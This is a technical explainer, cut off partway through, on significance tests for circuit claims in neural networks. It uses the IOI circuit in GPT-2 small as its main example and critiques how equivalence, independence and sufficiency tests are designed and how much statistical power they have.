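# Statistical Hypothesis Testing of Circuit Claims in Neural Networks

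## What a circuit claim says and what a significance test needs

A circuit claim is a claim that a small part of a neural network carries out one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. Chris Olah and colleagues introduced the idea of a circuit in 2020, and researchers have since proposed circuits in image and language models. They usually support a proposal with a score for how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full network. A significance test measures how often a stated baseline would score at least as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed a suite of such tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) and applied them to six circuits from the literature.

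*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and checking those hypotheses. Significance tests belong to the last step, but they depend on how the researcher chose the parts in the first.

### The network as a graph

The language models in question are Transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a number, the logit, for every token in their vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. Between input and output, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI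 model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP.

These components are connected through the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Each component takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split it into the contributions of individual components and represent the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the heads, MLP layers, input embeddings and output logits, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output forms part of the second's input. For GPT-2 small, the graph has 158 nodes and 11,611 edges, or 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

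Using heads and MLP layers as nodes is a convention. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single heads respond to several unrelated things and that some representations are spread over several layers. Other researchers have built graphs from neurons or from learned features. A circuit claim therefore always depends on how the network is divided into nodes.

Shi and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph that contains the input and output nodes and some of the edges that connect them. Its complement consists of all the edges that the circuit leaves out, with their nodes. The circuit hypothesis is the general conjecture that language models implement their capabilities through small subnetworks of this kind. This conjecture is too general to test directly, but researchers can test a specific candidate circuit for a specific task.

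A task consists of a dataset of inputs with their correct answers and a score for the model's output on each input. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In the sentence "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the right continuation is "Mary", and the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The score ignores all other words, and the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

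### Running a circuit on its own

To run a candidate circuit, which is a subgraph of the network, the experimenter must supply a value for each edge it leaves out. If the circuit omits the edge between two heads, for example, the later head still needs a value on that edge. Ablation means supplying a value that no longer carries information about the input.

In zero ablation, the experimenter sets every excluded edge to zero. On the sentence about Mary and John, this deletes everything those edges would have carried: which names occur, that John occurs twice, and that the grammar calls for a name at the end. Zero is also not a neutral value, because later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, classes zero ablation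 as typically out of distribution, meaning it puts most networks into states they do not reach in ordinary use.

Resample ablation uses real values from another sentence. The experimenter writes a corrupted version of the input, such as "When Sarah and Jamie went for a walk, April gave an apple to", runs the whole network on it and stores every component's output. The experimenter then runs the network on the original sentence, replacing the fresh value with the stored one on every edge outside the circuit. These edges still carry what the two sentences share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but nothing about Mary, John or which name appears twice. If the output still favours "Mary" over "John", that information must have travelled along the circuit's own edges. Shi and colleagues use this method for the IOI circuit and call it symmetric token replacement.

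Wang and colleagues chose a third option, mean ablation, which replaces each missing value with an average over many sentences. They averaged over sentences with three different names because every IOI sentence repeats a name. An average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, and detecting that repetition is part of what the circuit is supposed to do.

Experimenters can also ablate at different levels of detail. Replacing a whole head's output changes the input to every later component, whereas replacing the value on one edge changes the input to only one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that the same circuit's score changes with such choices, so a score can be interpreted only if the ablation is specified.

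### Faithfulness

With an ablation method fixed, the circuit C has an output for every input, just as the whole model M does. Faithfulness measures how closely the two agree. Shi and colleagues define it as an expected difference over the task data:

F(M, C) = E[ |s(M(x), y) − s(C(x), y)|ᵏ ], with k = 1 or 2

Here x is an input, y its correct answer, s the score, and E the average over the dataset. If the model puts "Mary" 3.5 logits above "John" and the circuit puts it 3.0 above, the sentence contributes 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.25 for k = 2. Lower values are better because they mean the circuit's scores are closer to the model's. A circuit that put "Mary" 6 logits ahead would therefore get a worse faithfulness score than the circuit at 3.0, even though it would do the task better than the model.

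Wang and colleagues used a slightly different quantity. They averaged the logit difference over all sentences, once for the model and once for the circuit, and then took the gap between the two averages. Errors on individual sentences can therefore cancel. If a circuit overshoots the model by 3 logits on one sentence and undershoots it by 3 on another, the gap between the averages is zero, while the formula of Shi and colleagues with k = 1 gives 3. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but misses it on many single sentences.

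### The criteria for the IOI circuit

The circuit Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 attention heads. They found it by working backwards from the output, looking at each step for the heads that most affected those they had already identified. In their account, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They left the MLP layers intact throughout, so the claim concerns only the attention heads.

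They set three criteria to check the claim. One is faithfulness, which requires a small gap |L(M) − L(C)|, where L is the average logit difference, M is the model and C is the circuit. They measured a gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's average logit difference of 3.56, and so credited the circuit with 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit may not contain everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical, separate paths, each sufficient to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that a search which favours small circuits is likely to drop the second path. GPT-2 small has roughly similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%,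 because other heads took over the copying.

Their second criterion, completeness, addresses this. For every set K of components inside the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole model should leave similar performance:

|L(C ∖ K) − L(M ∖ K)| should be small for every K ⊆ C

In the example with two paths, let the circuit be the first path and let K be the whole circuit. Removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, while the model still succeeds through its second path. The large gap shows that the circuit omits a path. A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small gaps. But a greedy search, which picked components one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so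 the circuit is not complete by their own criterion.

Minimality is the requirement that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. For each component v there should be some set K of other components such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference:

|L(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − L(C ∖ K)| should be large for some K ⊆ C ∖ {v}

Every component changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar.

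In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván used toy networks to show that the formulas do not always match the verbal definitions. In one example, node A does the task alone, and two other nodes output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing only one of these two ruins the result, so the circuit of all three nodes counts as minimal, even though both could be removed together without changing the result. They also point out that faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which K is empty.

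A more basic difficulty is that the criteria use the words "small" and "large" without giving numbers. Some recent work is similarly vague. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers "a substantial fraction" of the model's performance. Shi and colleagues' main objection to the evaluation of the IOI circuit is that the significance of its reported faithfulness score is unclear without a reference point. They give the score as 0.2, whereas the paper by Wang and colleagues has 0.46, but the objection holds for either figure. The circuit's 87% recovery of the logit difference would be unremarkable if most subgraphs with 26 heads recovered 80%, but strong evidence if hardly any recovered 5%.

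Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with one other, a naive circuit made of the main groups of heads, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer. The naive circuit's gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it had the better faithfulness score. Yet they considered it the worse explanation, and random removals more easily showed it to be incomplete. A single comparison circuit, built from heads they already believed to be important, cannot show how often an arbitrary subgraph would score as well.

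### The parts of a significance test

A coin example shows how a significance test works. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads and tosses it ten times. The null hypothesis, which the tester assumes is true and tries to reject, is that the coin is fair. The test statistic is the number of heads. The reference distribution gives the probability of each number of heads if the coin is fair: 1/1024 for ten, 10/1024 for nine, 45/1024 for eight, and so on. The rejection rule specifies which results are extreme enough to reject the null hypothesis. The tester chooses it so that the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most α, the significance level, usually 0.05. A fair coin gives nine or more heads with probability 11/1024, about 1.1%. Including eight heads would raise this to 5.5%, above the limit, so the rule is to reject at nine or ten heads.

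The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For nine heads it is 0.011, and for eight heads 0.055. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, which would also depend on how common loaded coins are.

A test can reject a true null hypothesis, which is a Type I error, or fail to reject a false one, which is a Type II error. The significance level α caps only the probability of a Type I error. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, ten tosses yield the nine or more heads needed to reject in only 38% of cases, so the test misses the bias more often than it detects it. With a hundred tosses, 59 heads are enough to reject, and the test will almost always detect the same bias.

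When a test has low power, a retained null hypothesis is weak evidence that the null is true, yet some circuit tests count it as a pass. A test with very high power can detect differences too small to matter. For example, a hundred thousand tosses will almost certainly show that a coin is biased if it lands heads 51% of the time, though most people wouldn't care about so slight a bias. Similarly, given enough sentences, a test will detect a difference between almost any circuit and the model it came from.

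Shi and colleagues give the same parts for circuits. The table uses their example of a comparison with random circuits.

| Part of the test | Coin | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | Heads in ten tosses of this coin | Faithfulness of the candidate circuit |
| Reference distribution | Heads in ten tosses of a fair coin | Faithfulness of circuits drawn at random |
| Null hypothesis | The coin is fair | The candidate beats a random circuit at most 90% of the time |
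| Statistic | Number of heads | Number of random circuits that the candidate beats |
| Rejection rule | Reject at nine or more | Reject if the number would be this high less than 5% of the time under the null |

Each random circuit corresponds to one coin toss, which lands heads when the candidate is closer to the whole model than the random circuit is. The null hypothesis allows for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, so ten heads in ten tosses would give a p-value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is too high to reject it. Even if every toss lands heads, the tester needs at least 29 random circuits to get a p-value below 0.05.

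Most of a significance test is routine to set up for a circuit, but there is no default reference distribution. To test whether a coin is biased, everyone compares it with a fair coin. For a circuit that recovers 87% of a logit difference, a researcher could use the whole model, random subgraphs of the same size, or the best circuit that the same search finds in a network with random weights. The circuit may look extraordinary in only some of these comparisons, so its p-value means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

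## Comparing the circuit with the whole model

The strictest standard for judging a circuit is the performance of the whole network. If a small subgraph carries out a behaviour, it should do the task about as well as the whole model, and the rest of the network should be unable to do it. Shi and colleagues check the circuit's performance with an equivalence test and the rest of the network with an independence test. A third strict test, for minimality, looks for unnecessary edges in the circuit. They also devised two less strict tests, which compare the circuit with random ones.

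### Six circuits and their results

Two of the six circuits tested are synthetic. They come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a program in a simple language called RASP into the weights of a Transformer, so researchers know in advance which parts of the network carry out the program. Researchers found the other four circuits in trained models.

| Circuit | Task | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
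| Tracr-P | Compute the proportion of tokens that are "x" | Compiled Transformer | Distance between correct and predicted output |
| Tracr-R | Reverse a short sequence | Compiled Transformer | Distance between correct and predicted output |
| Induction | Repeat an earlier continuation: "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" should lead to "ley" | 2-layer, 8-head Transformer without MLPs | Log probability of the right token |
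| IOI | Complete a sentence with the right name | GPT-2 small | Logit of the right name minus logit of the wrong one |
| Greater-than | Complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73 | GPT-2 small | Probability of valid years minus probability of the others |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in the description of a Python function | 4-layer Transformer without MLPs | Logit of the right name minus the highest logit among the wrong ones |

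Shi and colleagues use resample ablation for IOI, greater-than and docstring. The corrupted greater-than sentence has 01 as the last two digits of the first year, which makes almost any later year a valid answer. For induction, they use zero ablation, as did Conmy and colleagues, who found the induction circuit. They use a significance level of 0.05 throughout.

The next table shows the results of the three strict tests. The win rate is the share of inputs on which the circuit scores higher than the model, and the p-value is from the independence test.

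| Circuit | Win rate | Equivalence | p-value | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-P | – | Pass | 1.000 | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr-R | – | Pass | 1.000 | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 0.03 | Fail | 0.669 | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 0.24 | Fail | 0.01 | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 0.07 | Fail | 0.000 | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 0.10 | Fail | 0.01 | Fail | Pass |

The published table has ticks and crosses instead of "pass" and "fail", and according to its caption, a tick means that the test rejected the null hypothesis. This must be a mistake, because both Tracr circuits have a tick for independence with a p-value of 1.000, and no test rejects a null hypothesis at that value. In the appendix, a retained null counts as a pass for independence, and in the discussion, retaining the null is the desired result for both equivalence and independence. In all three strict tests,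 the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the desired property, so a circuit passes when there is too little evidence to reject the null. The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is also doubtful, because the appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as minimal.

### The equivalence test

On each input x with correct answer y, the test takes the difference between the circuit's score and the model's:

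Δ(x, y) = s(C(x), y) − s(M(x), y)

The circuit wins if Δ is positive. If circuit and model were equally good, each should win about half the time, so the null hypothesis is

H₀: | P(Δ > 0) − 1/2 | < ε

Shi and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.1, so they treat a circuit as equivalent to the model if its true probability of winning lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The test statistic t is the distance between the observed win rate and 1/2. For the p-value they assume a win probability of 0.6, at the edge of the tolerated range, because extreme results are likelier there than anywhere inside it. With n inputs,

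p = Σ C(n, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k with | k/n − 1/2 | ≥ t

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. If a circuit wins on 5 inputs out of 20, then t is 0.25, and the sum covers results of at most 5 or at least 15 wins. Their combined probability is about 0.13, so the test retains the null hypothesis and the circuit passes.

All four circuits from trained models had win rates well below 0.4. GPT-2 small outscored the IOI circuit on about three quarters of the sentences, and in the other three tasks the model outscored the circuit on at least 90% of inputs. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may be because circuits are only a small proportion of the model. These gaps are large enough to make the verdict of non-equivalence convincing for these circuits, if the win rate is the right measure.

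### Passing by lack of data

A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. A circuit that wins 5 of 20 comparisons has a win rate of 25%, far outside the tolerated range, but it passes because 20 inputs are too few to rule out a true rate of 40%, which is within the range. A circuit that wins 25 of 100 has the same win rate but fails, with a p-value of about 0.001. With six inputs or fewer, no circuit can fail, even if it loses every comparison.

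Sample size has a large effect on error rates. Suppose a circuit's true win probability is 25%, so it should fail. It passes about 77% of the time with 20 inputs, but only about 7% of the time with 100. A researcher can therefore make a circuit more likely to pass by collecting less data. Research on replication has had the same problem. Several large projects counted a study as replicated if the original and the repeat both found no significant effect. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, object that small enough samples can almost always produce this kind of success.

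The usual remedy is to exchange the hypotheses. Equivalence testing developed in pharmacokinetics, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. The null hypothesis is that the two differ by a relevant amount, and the maker has to collect enough data to reject it. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, apply this design to claims that two training methods perform equally well. For a true difference D and a margin δ, fixed before the experiment, the hypotheses are

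H₀: |D| ≥ δ against H₁: |D| < δ

The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that D is −δ or lower and the other of the hypothesis that D is δ or higher. The researcher claims equivalence only if both hypotheses are rejected, and reports the larger p-value. At a significance level of 0.05, the version Knopov and Shvai use amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for D lies entirely between −δ and δ.

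If the tolerance for a circuit's win rate is 0.1, the researcher would have to reject both a win probability of 0.4 or less and one of 0.6 or more. The table below compares the two designs on the same results, using exact binomial probabilities.

| Result | Null hypothesis: equivalent | Null hypothesis: not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wins in 20 | p ≈ 0.13, passes | p ≈ 0.95, equivalence not shown |
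| 25 wins in 100 | p ≈ 0.001, fails | p > 0.99, equivalence not shown |
| 10 wins in 20 | p = 1, passes | p ≈ 0.24, equivalence not shown |
| 50 wins in 100 | p = 1, passes | p ≈ 0.03, equivalence shown |

Under the standard design, even a perfect split of 10 wins in 20 is too little evidence, because a circuit with a true win rate of 60% would often produce it. The test therefore needs many more inputs. With 100 inputs, only 49, 50 or 51 wins are enough to show equivalence, and a circuit that truly wins half the time gets such a result only 24% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes roughly 200 inputs. Knopov and Shvai had the same problem with training runs. In an earlier study by Knopov, two methods differed by less than 0.006 on a performance measure that runs from 0 to 1, but with two runs per method the test could not show equivalence within 0.01. They later calculated that two runs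 had only about a 3% chance of showing it, and that an 80% chance would require 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical. For circuits, more inputs are usually easy to get, since the units are sentences and a researcher can generate thousands of IOI sentences from templates.

Researchers who study language models' internals already use this design for other questions. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, a 2026 paper, compares linear and nonlinear probes, which are small models that read information off a network's internal states. Its test counts the two kinds of probe as equivalent if their average difference across ten models is within a margin of 0.03.

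Researchers still have to choose the margin. In medicine, they can base it on patients' reports. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients say they feel slightly better once their score improves by 9 millimetres. A circuit's win rate has no comparable reference point, and a tolerance of 0.1 has no obvious practical meaning. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that the data support. For the IOI circuit, this margin would be 0.26, the distance between its win rate and 1/2, plus an allowance for sampling error. Readers could then judge whether that is close enough.

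### Signs without sizes

The equivalence test uses only the sign of Δ, not its size. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every sentence is almost perfectly faithful, but it never wins, so with enough sentences it fails. A circuit that is 3 logits above the model on half the sentences and 3 below on the rest wins half the time and passes, although its error of 3 logits is nearly as large as GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the IOI task. The win rates of Shi and colleagues therefore show that four circuits usually score below their models, but not by how much.

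A researcher could avoid this problem by testing faithfulness itself, with the null hypothesis that the average of |Δ| is at least δ, and claiming a match only if the upper end of a confidence interval falls below δ. The test uses |Δ| because positive and negative errors would cancel in the average of Δ. The circuit that is always 0.01 logits too low would pass for any reasonable δ, and the one that is always 3 logits off would fail. Changing the null hypothesis to non-equivalence would not solve the problem if the test still counted wins.

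Counting wins also rewards a circuit for doing the task better than the model does. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, separates two purposes that researchers often mix. One is to find the components that help the model do the task, for which higher performance is better. The other is to find all the components that affect the model's behaviour, including those that make it worse at the task, for which the best circuit is the one closest to the model. Testing a hypothesis about how the model works calls for this second standard. If GPT-2 small wrongly completes an IOI sentence with "John", a circuit that outputs "Mary" has failed to reproduce the model, but the equivalence test would count this as a win for the circuit.

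*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) proposes examining such cases separately. The researcher divides the prompts by whether the whole model answers them correctly, and uses the same division for every circuit and ablation method. On the prompts that the model gets wrong, a circuit agrees with the model only if it gives the same wrong answer. An additional measure separates disagreements where the circuit answers correctly from those where it gives a different wrong answer. On the standard IOI task, this check needs a large dataset because GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the correct one in fewer than 1% of sentences.

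### The independence test

In the independence test, Shi and colleagues run the candidate's complement on its own, with the candidate's edges ablated, and compare its scores with the whole model's. They argue that if the candidate performs the whole task, nothing relevant to the task should remain in the complement. The null hypothesis is that the complement's score and the model's score are statistically independent, meaning that how well the complement does on an input gives no information about how well the model does on it.

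A correlation coefficient would miss some kinds of dependence. If the complement scored well on the inputs where the model does very well or very badly, and poorly on those in between, the correlation could be zero even though the scores are closely related. Shi and colleagues therefore use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which detects nonlinear relationships as well. It compares inputs in pairs. For inputs i and j, let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of the complement's two scores and Lᵢⱼ the similarity of the model's two scores. A common measure of similarity is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by a parameter called the bandwidth. After centring both tables of similarities so that every row and column averages zero, the usual estimate for n inputs is

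HSIC = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ

The value is large if pairs of inputs on which the complement performs similarly tend to be pairs on which the model does too. It is close to zero if the two sets of similarities are unrelated.

Shi and colleagues use a permutation test to find out how large an HSIC value chance alone would produce. They compute HSIC for the real data, then shuffle the model's scores among the inputs, so that the complement's score on one sentence is paired with the model's score on another. Shuffling keeps both sets of scores but destroys any link between them. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which HSIC exceeds the real value.

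This formula gave the greater-than circuit a p-value of 0.000. A permutation test should never give a p-value of exactly zero, because the real arrangement is itself one of the possible arrangements, as *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains. The correction in *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) counts the shuffles that equal or exceed the real value, then adds one to both that count and the total number of shuffles. If none of 1,000 shuffles reached the real value, the p-value would be 1/1,001, and the greater-than circuit would still fail.

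The induction circuit is the only one from a trained model that passed, with a p-value of 0.669. Its HSIC of 0.001 matches, to three decimals, that of the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed. HSIC values are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on the bandwidth and the spread of the scores. But a p-value also depends on the amount of data, and the induction dataset has only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the Type II error of the equivalence and independence tests, which is passing a circuit that lacks the property. The induction circuit may therefore have passed because its complement is uninformative, or only because the test had too little power to detect the information that remains.

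More data would create the opposite problem, too much power. The null hypothesis in the equivalence test allows some tolerance, but the one in the independence test is complete independence, so with enough data even the faintest relationship would count against a circuit. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* has the same problem in a test with more than eleven thousand paired trials, and tests for equivalence instead. A similar test for circuits would set a limit on the strength of the dependence and require evidence that it is below that limit.

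Dependence is also an imperfect sign that the complement can do the task. Suppose the complement of a proposed IOI circuit put the right name exactly 3 logits ahead on every sentence. It would solve the task without the circuit, but a constant score is independent of every other variable, so the null hypothesis would be true and the circuit should pass. A complement that always puts the wrong name ahead could still make its circuit fail, if the wrong name's lead is smaller on the sentences where the model does well.

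Such a pattern can arise from the inputs. Some sentences are easier than others for almost any network, perhaps because the names are common or the wording is simple, and two systems that do well on the same inputs will have related scores even if no information passes between them. This effect can be strong. Knopov and Shvai found correlations between 0.79 and 0.92 in the scores that separately trained networks assigned to individual images. A circuit and its complement come from the same network and are run on the same sentences, so a significant HSIC may reflect shared difficulty. Shi and colleagues conclude from a rejection of independence that knocking out the circuit leaves some task-relevant information in place, but to support that conclusion, one would need to know how much dependence the inputs produce on their own.

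### The whole model as a candidate

A simple way to check the equivalence and independence tests is to run them on the entire network as the candidate circuit. This circuit reproduces the model perfectly and leaves nothing out, so it should pass both tests and fail only the minimality test.

The whole model fails the equivalence test as written when compared with itself. It ties on every input, so Δ is always zero. A win requires a positive Δ, so the win rate is 0. This is as far from 1/2 as possible, and with seven or more inputs the test rejects equivalence. The formula works only if ties are rare. Counting each tie as half a win would fix this, since the win rate would then be exactly 1/2.

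A less obvious problem is that the whole model can fail the independence test. Its complement has no edges, so under resample ablation the complement's output is the model's output on the corrupted sentence. In the greater-than task, the corrupted sentence always has 01 as the last two digits of the first year, so this output can't depend on the original digits. Shi and colleagues nevertheless score it against those digits. Most of the years to which the model assigns high probability count as valid if the original year is 1910, but few do if it is 1990. The empty complement's score therefore falls as the original year gets later. If GPT-2 small itself also does worse on late years, the two scores are dependent, and the whole model fails a test of whether it contains everything relevant to the task. Zero ablation can lead to the same result in the induction task, where the empty complement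 gives the same output for every text. That output may favour common tokens, which may also be easier for the model to predict.

One control would be to run the independence test with the whole model as the candidate circuit. This would measure the dependence that comes from the inputs and the scoring alone, and a circuit's result could then be compared with it.

Another limit of the equivalence test is that a circuit may pass it while containing nearly the whole model. Removing a hundred unimportant edges from GPT-2 small leaves more than 99% of the graph. The scores will change by tiny amounts, up on some sentences and down on others, so the remaining circuit may well score higher than the whole model about half the time. The claim that a small part of the network carries out the behaviour therefore needs separate support from the circuit's size and from the minimality test.

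### Tracr and planted circuits

Shi and colleagues present the results on the two Tracr circuits as validation of their criteria, but the passes are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Testing the criteria on these circuits is sound, because the compiler determines which edges carry out the program, so the true circuit is known and a good test should pass it.

The equivalence test has the same problem with the Tracr circuits as with the whole model. The circuits' output is identical to the model's by design, so every comparison is a tie. Shi and colleagues state that the null hypothesis is true here but the sign test can't be applied, and they don't report win rates. The two passes for equivalence are therefore based on how the circuits were built rather than on a test result.

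The independence test did run, and it gave an HSIC of 0.000 and a p-value of 1.000 for both circuits, possibly because the model's score never varied. The score is the distance between the correct and predicted outputs, which should be zero on every input, apart from rounding, if the program was compiled correctly. Shuffling a list of zeros changes nothing, so every shuffle would give the same HSIC as the original data. The p-value would be 1.000 if the software counted ties, but 0 under the published formula, which counts only shuffles that exceed the original value. With ties counted, any candidate circuit would pass, including an empty one, whose complement is the entire working model. If this explanation is right, only the minimality test could realistically have rejected the Tracr circuits.

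Two true circuits can show only that a test does not wrongly fail a correct circuit, not how often it passes an incorrect one. To measure that, researchers would have to plant a known circuit in a model and test damaged versions of it, for example with one true edge missing or several replaced by irrelevant ones. Repeating each test on many fresh samples would give the share of true circuits that fail and the share of damaged circuits that pass, for different amounts of data and kinds of damage.

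*InterpBench* (2024) provides suitable models, a collection of partly synthetic Transformers with known circuits, made for evaluating interpretability techniques. Mueller and colleagues followed its approach and trained a model to carry out the IOI task with a known circuit. They use it to score circuit search methods by how well each ranks the true edges above the others. This score measures the quality of a search method but doesn't show whether a significance test can tell a good circuit from a bad one. A brief literature search found no study that uses planted circuits to measure the error rates of the tests by Shi and colleagues.

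Work on search methods indicates which errors such a study should include. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods on 16 InterpBench cases and separates the true edges they miss from the false edges they add. Missed edges make up 72% to 81% of the errors, depending on the method, and the two methods with the fewest false edges miss between one and two true edges per case on average. A candidate circuit from such a search is therefore more likely to lack true edges than to contain false ones. An equivalence or independence test would need enough power to detect one or two missing edges, and nobody seems to have measured whether current versions have it.

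## Comparing the circuit with random subgraphs

None of the four circuits from trained models matches its whole model, but a circuit can fall short of the model and still be far better than an arbitrary part of it. Shi and colleagues' two less strict tests therefore compare the candidate circuit with random subgraphs of the same network. The sufficiency test compares how well each reproduces the model when run alone, and the partial necessity test compares how much damage removing each one does. Researchers can make both tests easier or harder by changing the size of the random subgraphs and the part of the network they come from.

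### The sufficiency test

Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by taking random walks through the model from an input node to the output. They add the edges of each walk to the circuit until it reaches a chosen size, so every edge lies on a complete path from input to output. They draw 100 random circuits for each comparison and measure faithfulness as the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's.

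The null hypothesis is that the candidate beats a random circuit less than 90% of the time:

H₀: P( F(M, C\*) < F(M, Cʳ) ) < q\*, with q\* = 0.9

Here C\* is the candidate, Cʳ is a random circuit, and lower values of F are better. The p-value is the probability of at least as many wins as observed if the true win rate is exactly q\*. For w wins against n random circuits,

p = Σ C(n, k) · q\*ᵏ · (1 − q\*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from w to n

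Against 100 random circuits, 95 wins give a p-value of 0.058 and 96 wins give 0.024, so the candidate needs 96 wins to pass.

Unlike in the equivalence test, a researcher can't get a circuit to pass by collecting less data, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit lacks the desired property. No candidate can pass if it is compared with fewer than 29 random circuits.

The test sometimes fails good circuits. A candidate that truly beats 95% of random circuits meets the required 90%, but it gets the 96 wins in 100 needed to pass only about 44% of the time. At a true rate of 98%, it passes about 95% of the time. With 1,000 random circuits instead of 100, the candidate with a true rate of 95% would almost always pass. More draws also allow a higher standard. Showing that a candidate beats 99% of random circuits takes at least 299 draws, which is practical because the software of Shi and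 colleagues evaluates hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card.

Drawing more random circuits reduces only the uncertainty about how random circuits perform. The test treats each circuit's faithfulness as exact, although it is an average over a limited set of inputs. A candidate that beats nearly every random circuit on the 40 induction sequences might do less well on other sequences.

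### Random circuits of different sizes

The simplest comparison is with random circuits of the same size as the candidate. Shi and colleagues also enlarged the random circuits to see how much of the model they needed to include to match the candidate. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

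The figure of 90% is less impressive than it sounds. A large random circuit can match the candidate by containing it, and the chance of this depends mainly on how many edges the candidate has. If a random circuit keeps each edge of the model with probability 0.9, it contains all of a 10-edge candidate about 35% of the time, but all of a 100-edge candidate only about once in 38,000 draws. Random walks give different figures, but the pattern is the same. A candidate with many edges can therefore beat very large random circuits because nearly all of them lack some of its edges. The docstring and induction circuits are small circuits in small models, so large random circuits contain them much more often, and the contrast between 90% and 30% is not evidence that the IOI circuit is the better explanation.

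Some random circuits contain the candidate circuit, which limits how strict the test can reasonably be. If 20% of the random circuits contain the candidate and perform about as well, even a perfect candidate can't be expected to beat 90% of them all. Shi and colleagues suggest capping the share it must beat at q\* = 1 − η, where η is the share of random circuits that contain the candidate.

They also use this share for a stricter comparison. If the candidate is the mechanism, they argue, a random circuit should be as faithful as the candidate only when it contains the candidate, so the two events should be equally likely at every circuit size. The docstring and induction circuits have similar win rates against random circuits but different chances of being contained in them, and the induction circuit comes closer to the expected match. This comparison is more informative than the win rate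 alone because it also predicts when the candidate should lose.

However, the prediction holds only under ideal conditions. None of the four circuits matches its model exactly, so a random circuit could come closer to the model without containing the candidate. Extra edges can also make a circuit worse, for example by adding heads that work against the right answer. The two probabilities may therefore differ even if the candidate is correct.

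### Knocking out the circuit

In the partial necessity test, the experimenter knocks out the candidate and runs its complement, as in the independence test. The result counts as a win if this takes the output further from the model's than knocking out a random circuit does. With a bar for the complement, the null hypothesis is

H₀: P( F(M, C̄\*) > F(M, C̄ʳ) ) ≤ q\*

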